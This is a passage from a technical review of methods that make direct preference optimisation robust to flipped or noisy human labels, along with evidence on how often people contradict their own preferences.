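| IPO | 11 | 1 | −3.4 | −9 |

Only the constant-error loss gives an answer almost no influence on training when the model strongly contradicts it. IPO gives such answers the most influence because its loss is squared.

### When the assumed rate is wrong

Suppose the true flip rate is 10% and people answer each question many times. The table shows the margins that cDPO and rDPO converge to for two pairs, with true margins of 1 and 3.

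| Assumed flip rate | cDPO, true margin 1 | cDPO, true margin 3 | rDPO, true margin 1 | rDPO, true margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.78 | 1.83 | 0.78 | 1.83 |
| 5% | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.87 | 2.22 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 1.32 | 1 | 3 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.93 | 1.44 | no limit |

rDPO removes only part of the distortion if the assumed error rate is too low, and it pushes the margins of easy pairs up without limit if the rate is too high. An assumed rate of 20%, for example, implies that at least a fifth of the answers to any question are wrong. Fewer are wrong for every pair with a true margin above 1.95, so no finite margin is large enough for those pairs. The constant-error loss gives the same margins as rDPO in this setting and has the same problem. cDPO always has a finite target margin, so a wrong rate does less harm, but no assumed rate makes cDPO accurate.

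ε is easy to overestimate because it covers only errors beyond those that the Bradley–Terry model already predicts on close calls. *ROPO* (2024) cites reports of 20–40% noise in preference data, but counts ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones, so using such a figure as ε would count the close calls twice. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the rate is known, and in practice recommend choosing it by cross-validation.

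Even with the right rate, rDPO needs about as much extra data as a symmetric loss. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many answers as DPO needs without flips, or 1.6 times as many when ε is 10%. The proof applies to models whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, as when researchers train only a language model's last layer. For a full neural network, their bound includes a term that doesn't shrink as the data grow.

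### The first tests of rDPO

In 2024 Chowdhury and colleagues trained the 2019 language model GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs of continuations whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, used 10,000 of these pairs for training and reversed 40% of the answers at random. The table gives the average reward after training, for direct training and for the older method with a separate reward model.

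| Answers | Loss | Direct training | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Logistic (DPO) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped | Logistic (DPO) | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped | Label smoothing (cDPO) | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped | Unbiased correction (rDPO) | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 40% flipped | Hinge (SLiC) | 0.90 | – |
| 40% flipped | Squared (IPO) | 0.82 | – |

rDPO matches training on correct answers, but the test suited it. Removing the close pairs left errors that were all uniform flips, as rDPO assumes.

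The ranking may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the losses favour margins of different sizes. If the better reply wins 60% of the recorded comparisons, the best-fitting margin is 0.08 for cDPO, 0.10 for IPO, 0.41 for DPO and 1 for the hinge loss. For rDPO at the true rate, it has no limit. The rewards in the direct-training column follow almost the same order. In this task, a model that moves further from its starting point in the right direction writes more positive reviews. A lower β allows more movement for the same margin, so it might have given the other losses part of the same gain. With a separate reward model, the scale of the margins probably matters less, because a second step trains the language model to maximise the reward. That could be why label smoothing helped there but not in direct training.

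They also tested the methods on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, whose flip rate is unknown. They tried four values of ε for rDPO and chose 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on part of the test set. They then measured how much training raised the share of the model's replies that a judging model preferred to the ones people had chosen. For GPT-2 Large, the improvement was 24.3% with rDPO, 22.2% with DPO and 18.3% with cDPO. For Llama-2 7B, it was 51.2%, 45.8% and 39.2%, in the same order. They give no margins of uncertainty for these figures, and they used the same ε for cDPO even though they had chosen it to suit rDPO.

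### How accuracy falls as flips increase

DPO can tolerate many flipped preference labels without correction if the data are simple enough and training is short. Im and Li (2025) prove this in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* for a family of losses that includes DPO, IPO and SLiC. They consider both uniform flips and Bradley–Terry noise.

The theorem covers a task with two possible replies. The model represents each prompt as a point on a sphere in d dimensions. These points form two equally large groups around two different directions, and a parameter γ measures how tightly each group clusters around its direction. People prefer one reply for every prompt in the first group and the other reply for every prompt in the second. Training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value.

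If the two directions are far enough apart, then with high probability the share of new prompts that the model gets wrong is at most

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))),

where c is a constant. The flip rate doesn't appear in this bound. It only has to stay below one half by an amount proportional to ((2 + γ)/γ)√(ln N/N), where N is the number of answers. Up to that point, more flips don't weaken the guarantee. With d = 4,096, as in Llama models, the exponential is about 0.02 for γ = 0.1 and below 10⁻³⁵ for γ = 0.5. The number of answers needed to tolerate a flip rate of ε grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), apart from logarithmic factors.

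The result makes sense because a model starts with every margin at zero, so all answers have the same influence on the first step, whichever loss the researcher uses. That step moves the weights along the sum of the difference vectors, and it tolerates uniform flips for the same reason the unhinged loss does. Correct and mistaken answers start to differ in influence only later in training.

Im and Li first checked the theorem on simulated points in 512 dimensions, with 100 runs per setting. Accuracy hardly fell until the flip rate neared 50% when the groups were tight, but it fell at much lower flip rates when the groups were loose or there were few answers. At a flip rate of 50% the answers carry no information, and accuracy averages 50%.

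They then trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from 2024, on statements that do or don't express a given attitude. The first set was about a desire to remove safety precautions, and the second was about a willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between agents that cannot communicate. The average representations of statements that did and didn't express the attitude were 5.1 apart in the first set and 18.3 apart in the second. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, accuracy on the second set stayed high up to a higher flip rate, while accuracy on the first set began a roughly linear decline sooner. A smaller model, which separated the two kinds of statement less, was less robust to flips, and a version of the 8B model already trained to follow instructions was the most robust.

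The theorem's conditions may not hold for these models. It requires a sufficiently large angle between the two groups' directions, but a rough calculation from Im and Li's published averages gives only about 2° for the first set and 8° for the second. The task is also much simpler than judging two long replies, where the better one can differ from the worse in many ways.

Im and Li suggest that developers measure the separation before training and, if it is low, switch to a noise-tolerant method. They didn't test such methods, so their results can show when plain DPO is likely to fail but not whether cDPO or rDPO would do better.

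They also expect the theorem to hold when each answer has its own flip rate, with the average rate in place of ε. This fails for some patterns of errors. Suppose the two groups' directions are 60° apart, and people get 40% of the answers wrong in the first group and none in the second, for an average of 20%. The first group then contributes a fifth of its full strength to the first training step. For a typical prompt in that group, the margin is proportional to 0.2 − cos 60°, or −0.3, so the model gets about half of all prompts wrong. If 20% of the answers in each group were flipped instead, the model would get typical prompts in both groups right.

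## Estimating the reliability of each answer, from 2024

Training with a single error rate treats all answers as equally reliable, even those that contradict the rest of the data. Several methods since 2024 estimate each answer's reliability separately. Most compare the answer with the model's own prediction and give it less influence when the two disagree.

### The chance that a recorded answer is right

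Suppose the model gives the recorded preference a probability of p, and a share η of all answers are right. The record could have come about in two ways. Either the person has that preference and reported it correctly, which has probability pη, or they have the opposite preference and reported it wrongly, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − η). The chance that the answer is right is therefore

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

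With a flip rate of 10% and p = 0.05, w is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 0.32. If p is 0.1, the same as the flip rate, w is 0.5. If the model assigns equal probability to both preferences, p is 0.5 and w is 0.9.

Training can then give the recorded preference a weight of 0.32 and the opposite one a weight of 0.68. The net pull on the margin is w(1 − p) − (1 − w)p = w − p, which is 0.27 here, compared with 0.95 in DPO. The pull is still towards the recorded preference because the model had given the opposite one a probability of 0.95, which is higher than its weight of 0.68.

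The 2017 constant-error loss has exactly the same effect on training if it assumes the same error rate. The newer methods learn that rate or use a different formula.

### RE-PO: a reliability for each annotator

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each annotator their own reliability η. Their algorithm uses expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating something hidden, in this case whether each answer is right, and refitting the model to those estimates. For each batch of comparisons, the program:

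1. computes w for every answer from the current model and the annotator's current η,
2. takes a training step that weights the recorded preference by w and its opposite by 1 − w,
3. moves each annotator's η a tenth of the way towards the average w of their answers in the batch.

Every η starts at 0.9. If the data don't identify the annotators, the program estimates a single η for everyone. Dawid and Skene used the same kind of procedure in 1979 to estimate observers' error rates.

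Cao and colleagues prove that η converges to the annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities are already correct. This is a strong condition, since training is supposed to produce those probabilities. In a test with a small model and artificial flips, though, the estimates closely followed the true reliabilities.

They also write that an answer with w near 0 reverses the direction of training. With the DPO loss, this can't happen while η is above one half, because w is then always larger than p. A contradicted answer has less influence, but it still moves training in the same direction. If an annotator's η falls below one half, however, all of their answers move training in the opposite direction.

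The RE-PO experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with no flips added to the training data. The models were scored on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each reply with a reference reply. When the models were trained on replies to UltraFeedback prompts, the length-corrected win rate rose from 28.5% with DPO to 35.5% with RE-PO for Mistral, and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama. When they were trained on MultiPref, a collection of comparisons by 227 human annotators, it rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. The gains on MultiPref were similar with a second judging model.

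The seven-point gain for Mistral depends on the settings, which Cao and colleagues chose using results on the same benchmark. Starting η at 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9 gave a win rate of about 31%. With the two slowest update speeds for η, the win rate without the length correction was lower than DPO's.

### Dr.DPO: more weight for answers the model already fits

Dr.DPO needs no error rate. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, give each answer a weight proportional to P^(1/β′), where P is the probability the model assigns to it and β′ is a setting, normally 1. The loss is

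−β′ ln [average of P^(1/β′)].

For two answers whose log-probabilities are −0.1 and −1.0, the weights are about 1.4 and 0.6 at β′ = 1. At β′ = 0.1 they are about 2.0 and almost 0, so the second answer has almost no effect. As β′ grows, the weights become nearly equal and the method approaches DPO.

Wu and colleagues' objective chooses the reweighting with the highest log-likelihood, which is the best case for the model. They present this as distributionally robust optimisation, but that method optimises against the worst case and would emphasise the answers that the model fits badly.

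A better explanation of why Dr.DPO tolerates flips is that, at its default setting of β′ = 1, it has the same best model over a whole data set as the sigmoid loss. Minimising Dr.DPO's loss then means maximising the average of P, and the sigmoid loss is 1 − P. Because the sigmoid loss is symmetric, uniform flips leave the best model unchanged as long as their rate is below 50%.

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's human comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, after reversing between 0% and 40% of them at random. With no added reversals, Dr.DPO ranked 66.2% of held-out pairs correctly and DPO 63.6%. With 40% reversed, Dr.DPO ranked 58.8% correctly and DPO 55.2%. They also asked GPT-4 to compare the models' replies with the ones people had chosen. With no added reversals, Dr.DPO won 56.7% of these comparisons and DPO 54.4%. With 40% reversed, Dr.DPO won 61.7% and DPO 49.0%.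 There is no obvious reason why reversing 40% of the training comparisons should improve Dr.DPO's replies, so the win rates probably contain errors of several points.

Dr.DPO's gain doesn't seem to come from moving further from the starting model, because with 40% of the comparisons flipped, it stayed slightly closer to that model than DPO did. Moving further may have helped rDPO in its first tests.

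### DPO-PRO: uncertainty about a split vote

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, start from q, the share of votes for one reply over the other. The votes can come from several people or from repeated queries to a language model. Their method, DPO-PRO, assumes the true share may differ from q by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ is a setting. It then trains on the share in that range that gives the current model the highest loss.

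The worst case always favours the reply that the model ranks lower. As long as the shifted share stays between 0 and 1, the result is the DPO loss plus a charge on the size of the margin:

√(ρq(1 − q)) · |m|.

If 80% of the votes favour a reply and ρ is 0.1, the worst-case share is 67%, and the target margin falls from 1.39 to 0.72. With the same ρ, the target margin is exactly zero if the vote share is between roughly 35% and 65%. With only one vote, q is 0 or 1, so the penalty disappears and DPO-PRO is the same as DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing a q of 1 with a slightly smaller number.

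They tested DPO-PRO on Phi-3-mini, a small language model, with UltraFeedback prompts and replies. A reward model supplied the preference probabilities, which they mixed with the opposite probabilities at rates of 0%, 30% and 60%. They report that DPO-PRO beat the other methods at every rate when a reward model was the judge, but in their results DPO was ahead at 30%, with a win rate of 28.2% against at most 27.8% for DPO-PRO. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO was ahead at 0% and 30% for every value of ρ they tried, and DPO-PRO only at 60%. At that rate most of the training signal is reversed, so a method that learns less from it has an advantage.

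Kim and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B to write reward functions for a maternal health programme that must decide whom to phone. GPT-4o-mini supplied the preferences and judged the results. Without added noise, DPO-PRO had a win rate of 35.3%, compared with 55.0% for DPO. At a noise rate of 30%, DPO-PRO had 63.9%, compared with 45.0% for DPO. Here too, a method did much better on noisier data, so neither gap is reliable.

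### PLC-DPO: keep, reverse or neutralise

Two replies may be equally good, in which case neither order is right. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, therefore sort answers into three states: clean, flipped and tied. For each pair, the program:

1. standardises the margin, z = (m − running average of the margins)/running standard deviation,
2. gives the states scores of z/0.55 for clean, −z/0.55 for flipped and −|z|/1.15 for tied, plus a constant for each, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1,
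3. mixes three losses in those proportions: the DPO loss, the DPO loss with the answer reversed, and ln(1 + e^|m|), which pulls the margin towards zero,
4. blends the mixture with the ordinary DPO loss, giving the mixture more influence when one state clearly stands out.

Unlike RE-PO, this method can reverse a single answer. But because it standardises each margin relative to the average, it can count an answer as flipped even when the model gives that answer a probability above 50%. Suppose the average margin is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the three constants are equal. An answer with a margin of 1, to which the model assigns a probability of 73%, then gets a weight of 0.91 for "flipped". This may partly explain why the program gave the "flipped" state 26.5% of the total weight in a test with 5% added flips.

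The tied state has less effect than the flipped state. With equal constants it never has the largest weight, and near z = 0 no state clearly outweighs the others, so the program reverts to ordinary DPO. Removing the tied state from a 1.5-billion-parameter model's training reduced the average win rate against DPO only from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flipped state reduced it to 51.6%. But when Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the training pairs with pairs of equally rated replies, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons with a DPO model trained on the same data, while RE-PO, which has no tied state, won 51.6%.

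To compare base models, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback, without added flips. PLC-DPO's replies won 60.7% of comparisons with DPO's on average across seven sets of prompts, with the Skywork reward model as judge. The size of the gain depends on the judge. On the Vicuna benchmark's 80 prompts, the Qwen model's win rate over DPO was 76.9% with Skywork and 61.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

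### Other ways to set the weights

ROPO, from 2024, alternates between reducing the influence of uncertain answers during training and removing suspect ones. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) uses a small neural network to learn the weights. The network takes the margin m and the sum of the two replies' rewards, and returns a and b, which give the answer a weight of σ(am + b). With a = 1 and b = 2.2, this is the formula for w at a flip rate of 10%.

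Training such a network normally requires some answers known to be correct. Qu and colleagues avoid this requirement by translating each prompt into Chinese and back, and training the network so that the language model's preference between the replies stays the same. However, that preference can stay the same and still be wrong. The researchers report improvements over other DPO methods on summaries and dialogues with randomly flipped answers, mainly at medium and high flip rates.

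A reply can also be partly good. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights tokens, the words or word fragments that make up a reply, instead of whole answers. In theory, a token should get less weight when the answer is likely to be flipped and the token would change the model a lot. Calculating these weights exactly takes a lot of computation, so *PORT* compares the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens at the same position in the two replies. Those tokens may have little to do with each other, since two replies rarely make the same point at the same word.

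### When the model overrules people

Like bounded losses and filters, these methods can treat correct answers as errors when the answers reflect something the model hasn't learned, such as a need for step-free access. Giving those answers less weight makes the need harder to learn, so the model continues to assign them low probability.

RE-PO can extend this doubt to all of a person's answers. Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer long replies, 20% always prefer short ones, and the model has reached a margin of 3 in favour of long replies. For a person in the minority, w is 0.31 at the starting reliability of η = 0.9. One full update therefore lowers that person's η to 0.31, and a second lowers it to 0.02. The running average used in practice lowers η more slowly. Once η is below one half for the minority, each of their votes for a short reply counts as evidence for long ones, and nothing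 limits the margin any more. DPO would have settled at a margin of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.4, which reflects the split.

An annotator who disagrees less often can also lose influence. If they share the majority's view on half of the questions and oppose it on the other half, always at a margin of 3, their η settles at 0.5. Then w equals p, and none of their answers has any influence, including those that match the majority's view.

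We don't know how often this happens with real annotators. On MultiPref, Cao and colleagues found that most annotators had a reliability near 1 but a group had much lower values, regardless of the starting value. They call this group noisy but didn't check whether its members were careless or had different tastes. Cho and colleagues classify 4,774 of the 10,461 MultiPref pairs as divided, 1,274 as mostly tied and 4,413 as unanimous. Asking annotators some questions twice would help distinguish carelessness from different tastes, because someone with unusual but settled tastes should usually repeat their answer.

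Cao and colleagues concede that a badly misaligned model could assign high confidence to wrong answers, and their main safeguard is to start from a capable one. PLC-DPO makes no corrections during the first 7% of training, and afterwards makes strong ones only when one state stands out. Removing both precautions lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average win rate from 59.0% to 48.9%, slightly below DPO. In a separate test on the 7-billion-parameter model, removing only the initial delay made almost no difference.

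Cho and colleagues also checked whether the program identifies the answers that need correcting. After they flipped 20% of the answers, a flipped answer had a higher "flipped" weight than an unaltered one in 73% of comparisons between the two kinds, where guessing would give 50%. Lengthening the delay to 30% of training left this figure unchanged. On unaltered data, the weights also predicted fairly well which answers conflicted with the Skywork reward model's scores. But Skywork was also used to evaluate the main experiments, so this agreement can't show whether the weights and Skywork share a bias.

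The program did worse when the flips fell on difficult pairs. The figure was 29% with 5% of the labels flipped, 49% with 20% and 59% with 30%. At the lowest rate, the program thus rated unaltered labels as less reliable than flipped ones. Some unaltered labels are also wrong, so the measure is imperfect. Still, people change their minds more often on hard choices, so these flips probably resemble human errors more closely than random flips do.

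These safeguards use only information from the model. DPO-PRO takes its uncertainty from the votes instead, so an answer loses no weight for contradicting the model. However, it needs several votes on each pair, and most preference datasets have only one.

### From artificial flips to real answers

Gains on artificially flipped labels carry over only partly to data without added flips. The table gives win rates for both cases. These can be compared only within a method, because the opponents differ between methods. PLC-DPO was compared against the DPO model, so DPO scores 50% there by definition. The DPO-PRO rows use ρ = 0.03.

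| Method and model | Answers | Added flips | Judge | DPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO, Mistral-7B | MultiPref (human) | None | AlpacaEval 2 | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RE-PO, Llama-3-8B | MultiPref (human) | None | AlpacaEval 2 | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Dr.DPO, Pythia-2.8B | Anthropic (human) | None | GPT-4 | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| Dr.DPO, Pythia-2.8B | Anthropic (human) | 40% | GPT-4 | 49.0% | 61.7% |
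| DPO-PRO, Phi-3-mini | UltraFeedback | None | GPT-4o-mini | 43.8% | 41.7% |
| DPO-PRO, Phi-3-mini | UltraFeedback | 30% | GPT-4o-mini | 36.2% | 33.3% |
| DPO-PRO, Phi-3-mini | UltraFeedback | 60% | GPT-4o-mini | 27.0% | 29.0% |
| PLC-DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | Anthropic (human) | None | Skywork | 50% | 56.5% |
| PLC-DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | Nectar | None | Skywork | 50% | 50.0% |
| PLC-DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | Nectar | 20% | Skywork | 50% | 56.5% |
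| PLC-DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | Nectar | 30% | Skywork | 50% | 72.3% |

The Nectar rows are the clearest comparison because only the flip rate changes. PLC-DPO has a large advantage when 30% of the labels are flipped and no advantage when none are. On unaltered human answers, the three methods tested gained between two and seven points. Unaltered answers can still contain mistakes, and Wu and colleagues take Dr.DPO's gain on the original data as a sign that it already had errors.

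Gains of two or three points are close to what chance can produce. Cho and colleagues trained DPO with three random seeds and compared the results with one fixed DPO run. The average win rate was 47.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 41.3% on Vicuna, even though both sides used the same method. Most of the other figures come from single runs.

Rival researchers have also had trouble reproducing the gains. Cho and colleagues retrained the earlier methods on unaltered UltraFeedback data, whose preferences come from a language model's ratings. Against DPO, RE-PO won 48.0% of comparisons, Dr.DPO won 50.2% and ROPO won 59.6%. On Anthropic's human preference data, RE-PO won 46.7%. Cho and colleagues used the same training recipe for every method, which may not have suited RE-PO, and they were promoting a method of their own. Kim and colleagues found that, on unaltered data, Dr.DPO did slightly better than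 DPO according to one judge and slightly worse according to another.

Even a real gain on unaltered data may not come from correcting labels. The HH-Golden collection replaces the preferred replies in Anthropic's data with better ones, which should make its labels more reliable. If PLC-DPO helped mainly by correcting labels, it should gain little there, but it won 74.3% of comparisons with DPO, its best result on the four unaltered collections that Cho and colleagues include in their overall average. A baseline they call rDPO did better, at 78.9%. Judging by the paper they cite for it, this baseline is a method that penalises long replies, not the correction for flipped labels.

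## How often people contradict themselves, measured from 2024 to 2026

In a simulation, researchers choose the flip rate. With real answers they have to estimate it, and the most direct way is to ask the same person the same question again. If each answer is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, two answers agree with probability

(1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε).

An agreement rate of 82% therefore corresponds to a flip rate of 10%. The formula misses errors that the person repeats.

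### Ten sessions of kidney allocation

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people online for one study and 82 for another. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two hypothetical patients who needed the same kidney, and they could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. Most of the pairs were random, but six appeared in every session, and twice per session in the larger study. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make repeats harder to recognise.

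Both studies included only people who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 in the smaller and 52 in the larger. They also excluded any session in which someone failed an attention check. Careless people were probably more likely to drop out, so the results may understate how often a typical respondent gives inconsistent answers.

Stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated case that went to the patient they chose more often. It ranges from 50% to 100%.

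| Repeated cases | Smaller study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy cases | 99.0–99.5% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Three cases meant to divide opinion | 89.7–95.3% | 85.8–87.9% |

Only one case in the smaller study really divided opinion, and its answers were 89.7% stable. Boerstler and colleagues say people changed their answers to controversial cases about 10–18% of the time, although the averages for individual cases imply 10–14%. Consistency varied widely between people. In each of the larger study's hard cases, between 15 and 23 people always chose the same patient, while three or four split their choices almost evenly. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any repeated case.

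Stability overstates consistency, because one answer usually gets ahead by chance. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would appear 59% stable on average. The published averages and standard deviations imply that a person who answered one of the larger study's hard cases twice would give different answers about a fifth of the time.

Haste doesn't seem to cause the contradictions. In the hard cases, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 11.4 to 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 to 10.0 seconds for the others. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either. In one easy case the patients differed on all five features, as they did in the hard cases, and answers were still 99.0% stable.

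How close the two options are matters more. Boerstler and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry weights to each person's answers and found that, in the hard cases, answers were more stable when the gap between the two patients' scores was larger (a correlation of 0.43). Part of this is circular, because they included the repeated answers in the fit, and inconsistent answers to a case pull its fitted gap towards zero. In their follow-up with 404 people, Keswani and colleagues fitted the weights only to the cases that weren't repeated and still found that answers were less stable when the scores were closer. *Compare without Despair* (2024) reports a similar pattern for text, with human raters more consistent when two models' outputs are easier to tell apart.

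### Fitted models that differ between sessions

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session's answers and checked how often two models made the same prediction across all possible pairs of patients. They used logistic regression and random forests, a more flexible method that combines many decision trees. For comparison, they invented a respondent who applied a fixed rule without ever making a mistake. These are the results for the larger study:

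| Models compared | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Invented respondent, different sessions | 89.3% | 88.6% |
| Same person, different sessions | 82.7% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 77.7% | 73.4% |

Sixty answers are too few to determine a model exactly, so even the invented respondent's models disagree on about 11% of pairs. Real people's models agree less often, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people change how they decide. However, a person with fixed weights who sometimes makes mistakes on close calls would also produce models that differ more than the invented respondent's.

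Errors of that kind wouldn't make the models differ more over time. Keswani and colleagues found that the models did agree less as the gap between sessions grew, though the correlation was only −0.12. They then split people at the median on two measures, the stability of their repeated answers and the stability of their fitted models. This gave a group of 147 people who were stable on both and a group of 153 who were unstable on both. Bradley–Terry models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group. In that group, models trained on one session also got significantly worse as time passed in three of four tests.

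### Scores for similar prompts

Datasets of human judgements about language models rarely repeat a question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, therefore compared the scores each annotator gave for similar prompts. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training models on people's judgements.) The researchers counted a pair of prompts as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs in PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, and on 36.7% in PluriHarms, where they score how harmful a prompt is.

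These figures are not flip rates, because two similar prompts in PRISM can have replies of different quality, which deserve different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues flagged 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) in one sample, but only 65 of the 136 had identical replies. The much higher median seems to come from a larger pool, in which 54–55% of pairs were inconsistent whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical. Differences between the replies are a likelier explanation than the wording of the prompts, because if annotators were reacting to the wording, more similar prompts should have had closer scores.

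The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged only three pairs to be equivalent, and in each of the other four they expected one prompt to score as more harmful. Their breakdown implies that in 106 of the 240 flagged cases, the annotator gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful.

The three pairs of equivalent prompts are better evidence of inconsistency. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average scores for these two prompts were also 15 points apart, so the wording shifted many people's scores in the same direction, and adding more annotators wouldn't remove that error.

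Researchers also found 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator had scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person scored a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, we can't tell how common they are. A change in scores also doesn't necessarily reverse a comparison, since someone in a harsher mood may score both replies 20 points lower and still prefer the same one.

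### The same replies three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small but more direct test. The researchers asked 87 people to compare two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One reply was written with access to stored facts about the person, and the other without. Ten of them returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers.

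People preferred the same reply again 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers had picked pairs of replies that differed substantially, so near-identical text can't explain the changes in preference.

If every disagreement were a reversal, 68% agreement would imply a flip rate of 20%. But people could also answer "about the same", and some may have switched to that. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the overall agreement rate runs from about 57% to 77%, even if we ignore that the answers came from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

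The researchers then trained and tested their reward model only on strong preferences. It predicted 72.8% of them, which the researchers describe as approaching the 73.9% consistency of people's own answers. A model could score higher than 73.9%. If that agreement rate reflects independent reversals, people reverse their true preferences in about 15% of answers, and a model that knew those preferences would match the other 85%.

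### How the noise assumptions compare

A noise model that flips every answer with the same probability fits the kidney data badly, because people in the larger study went against their usual choice at most 1% of the time on easy cases and 12–14% of the time on hard ones. A Bradley–Terry model can produce both rates, with score differences of about 4.6 or more for the easy cases and just under 2 for the hard ones.

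The easy cases also imply that errors equally likely on every question affect at most about 1% of answers here. Christiano and colleagues in effect assumed 5% in 2017, and Chowdhury and colleagues chose 10% for rDPO. At 10%, rDPO would raise the margins of all three easy cases without limit. Annotators who compare long replies may make more of these errors, though, since the returning ChatGPT users failed to repeat 26% of even their strong preferences.

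Error rates of 12–20% are also a problem for methods that give each answer its own outlier term, because these methods rely on most of the terms being zero. These rates are too high for the R³M theorem, which allows only a vanishing share of corrupted answers.

Most errors on close calls don't need an outlier term, because a logistic loss already allows for them. An outlier term is useful for the large, rare errors on easy cases. A researcher who set the penalty so that the program flagged 14% of answers would risk discarding many correct ones. Discarding all the hard cases isn't a good solution either, because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, they reveal the most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

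RE-PO's assumption that each annotator has a single reliability has mixed support. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much an annotator's harm scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much random sets of that person's scores varied. The ratio of the two differed more between themes (variance 0.036) than between annotators (0.008), and demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted it. In the kidney follow-up, by contrast, stability differed more between people than between cases after adjusting for difficulty.

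### Slip, missing preference or change of mind

Suppose three people each compare options A and B ten times. Mia chooses A every time except once in the middle, which looks like a slip. Noor switches back and forth, choosing each option five times, which suggests no preference. Tom chooses A five times and then B five times, which suggests he changed his mind. Noor and Tom both have a stability of 50%, so only the order of their answers distinguishes them. With just two answers each, all three people could have the same record of one A and one B. Models that allow cycles can't remove this ambiguity, because they also give each pair a single strength of preference.

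In the larger kidney study, people had to confirm every choice in a window that also let them go back. They went back less than 2% of the time on each of the repeated cases, so few of the changed answers were slips of the finger. Ghafouri and colleagues did find some apparent inattention in PRISM, where one annotator gave a reply that only repeated the prompt a score of 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.

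They argue, however, that many annotators have no settled preference to report. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly over time, and the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for one. They classify 25 of the 44 PRISM cases as "non-attitudes", with no preference behind the score, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Four look like mistakes in doing the task, and one looks like a real but unsettled view.

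The researchers based this classification on their own reading of the content and didn't ask the annotators. For example, they put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges among the non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. Boerstler and colleagues suggest a milder explanation for wavering on close calls, that the person is indifferent. An indifferent person can have a stable utility function that gives the two options equal values.

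Defenders of the standard approach can reply that a richer noise model would account for all of these contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree. When someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, the researchers accept that as a weak preference worth training on, but they object that the same percentage could come from someone who has no view or who reacts to the wording.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) provides evidence that people really do change their minds. It followed eight users of language models for two weeks and collected 182 conversations. In interviews, participants described revising their opinion of a reply after running its code or trying its ideas. One followed a recipe, needed YouTube to make sense of it, and ended up with less food than expected. These later judgements are better informed, so it would be a mistake to treat them as noise. A sample of eight people is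 too small to estimate how often such changes happen.

Keswani and colleagues found that people with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. These people may have been tired, which would make the early sessions the better guide to their values, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later sessions.

### What each reading implies for the fit

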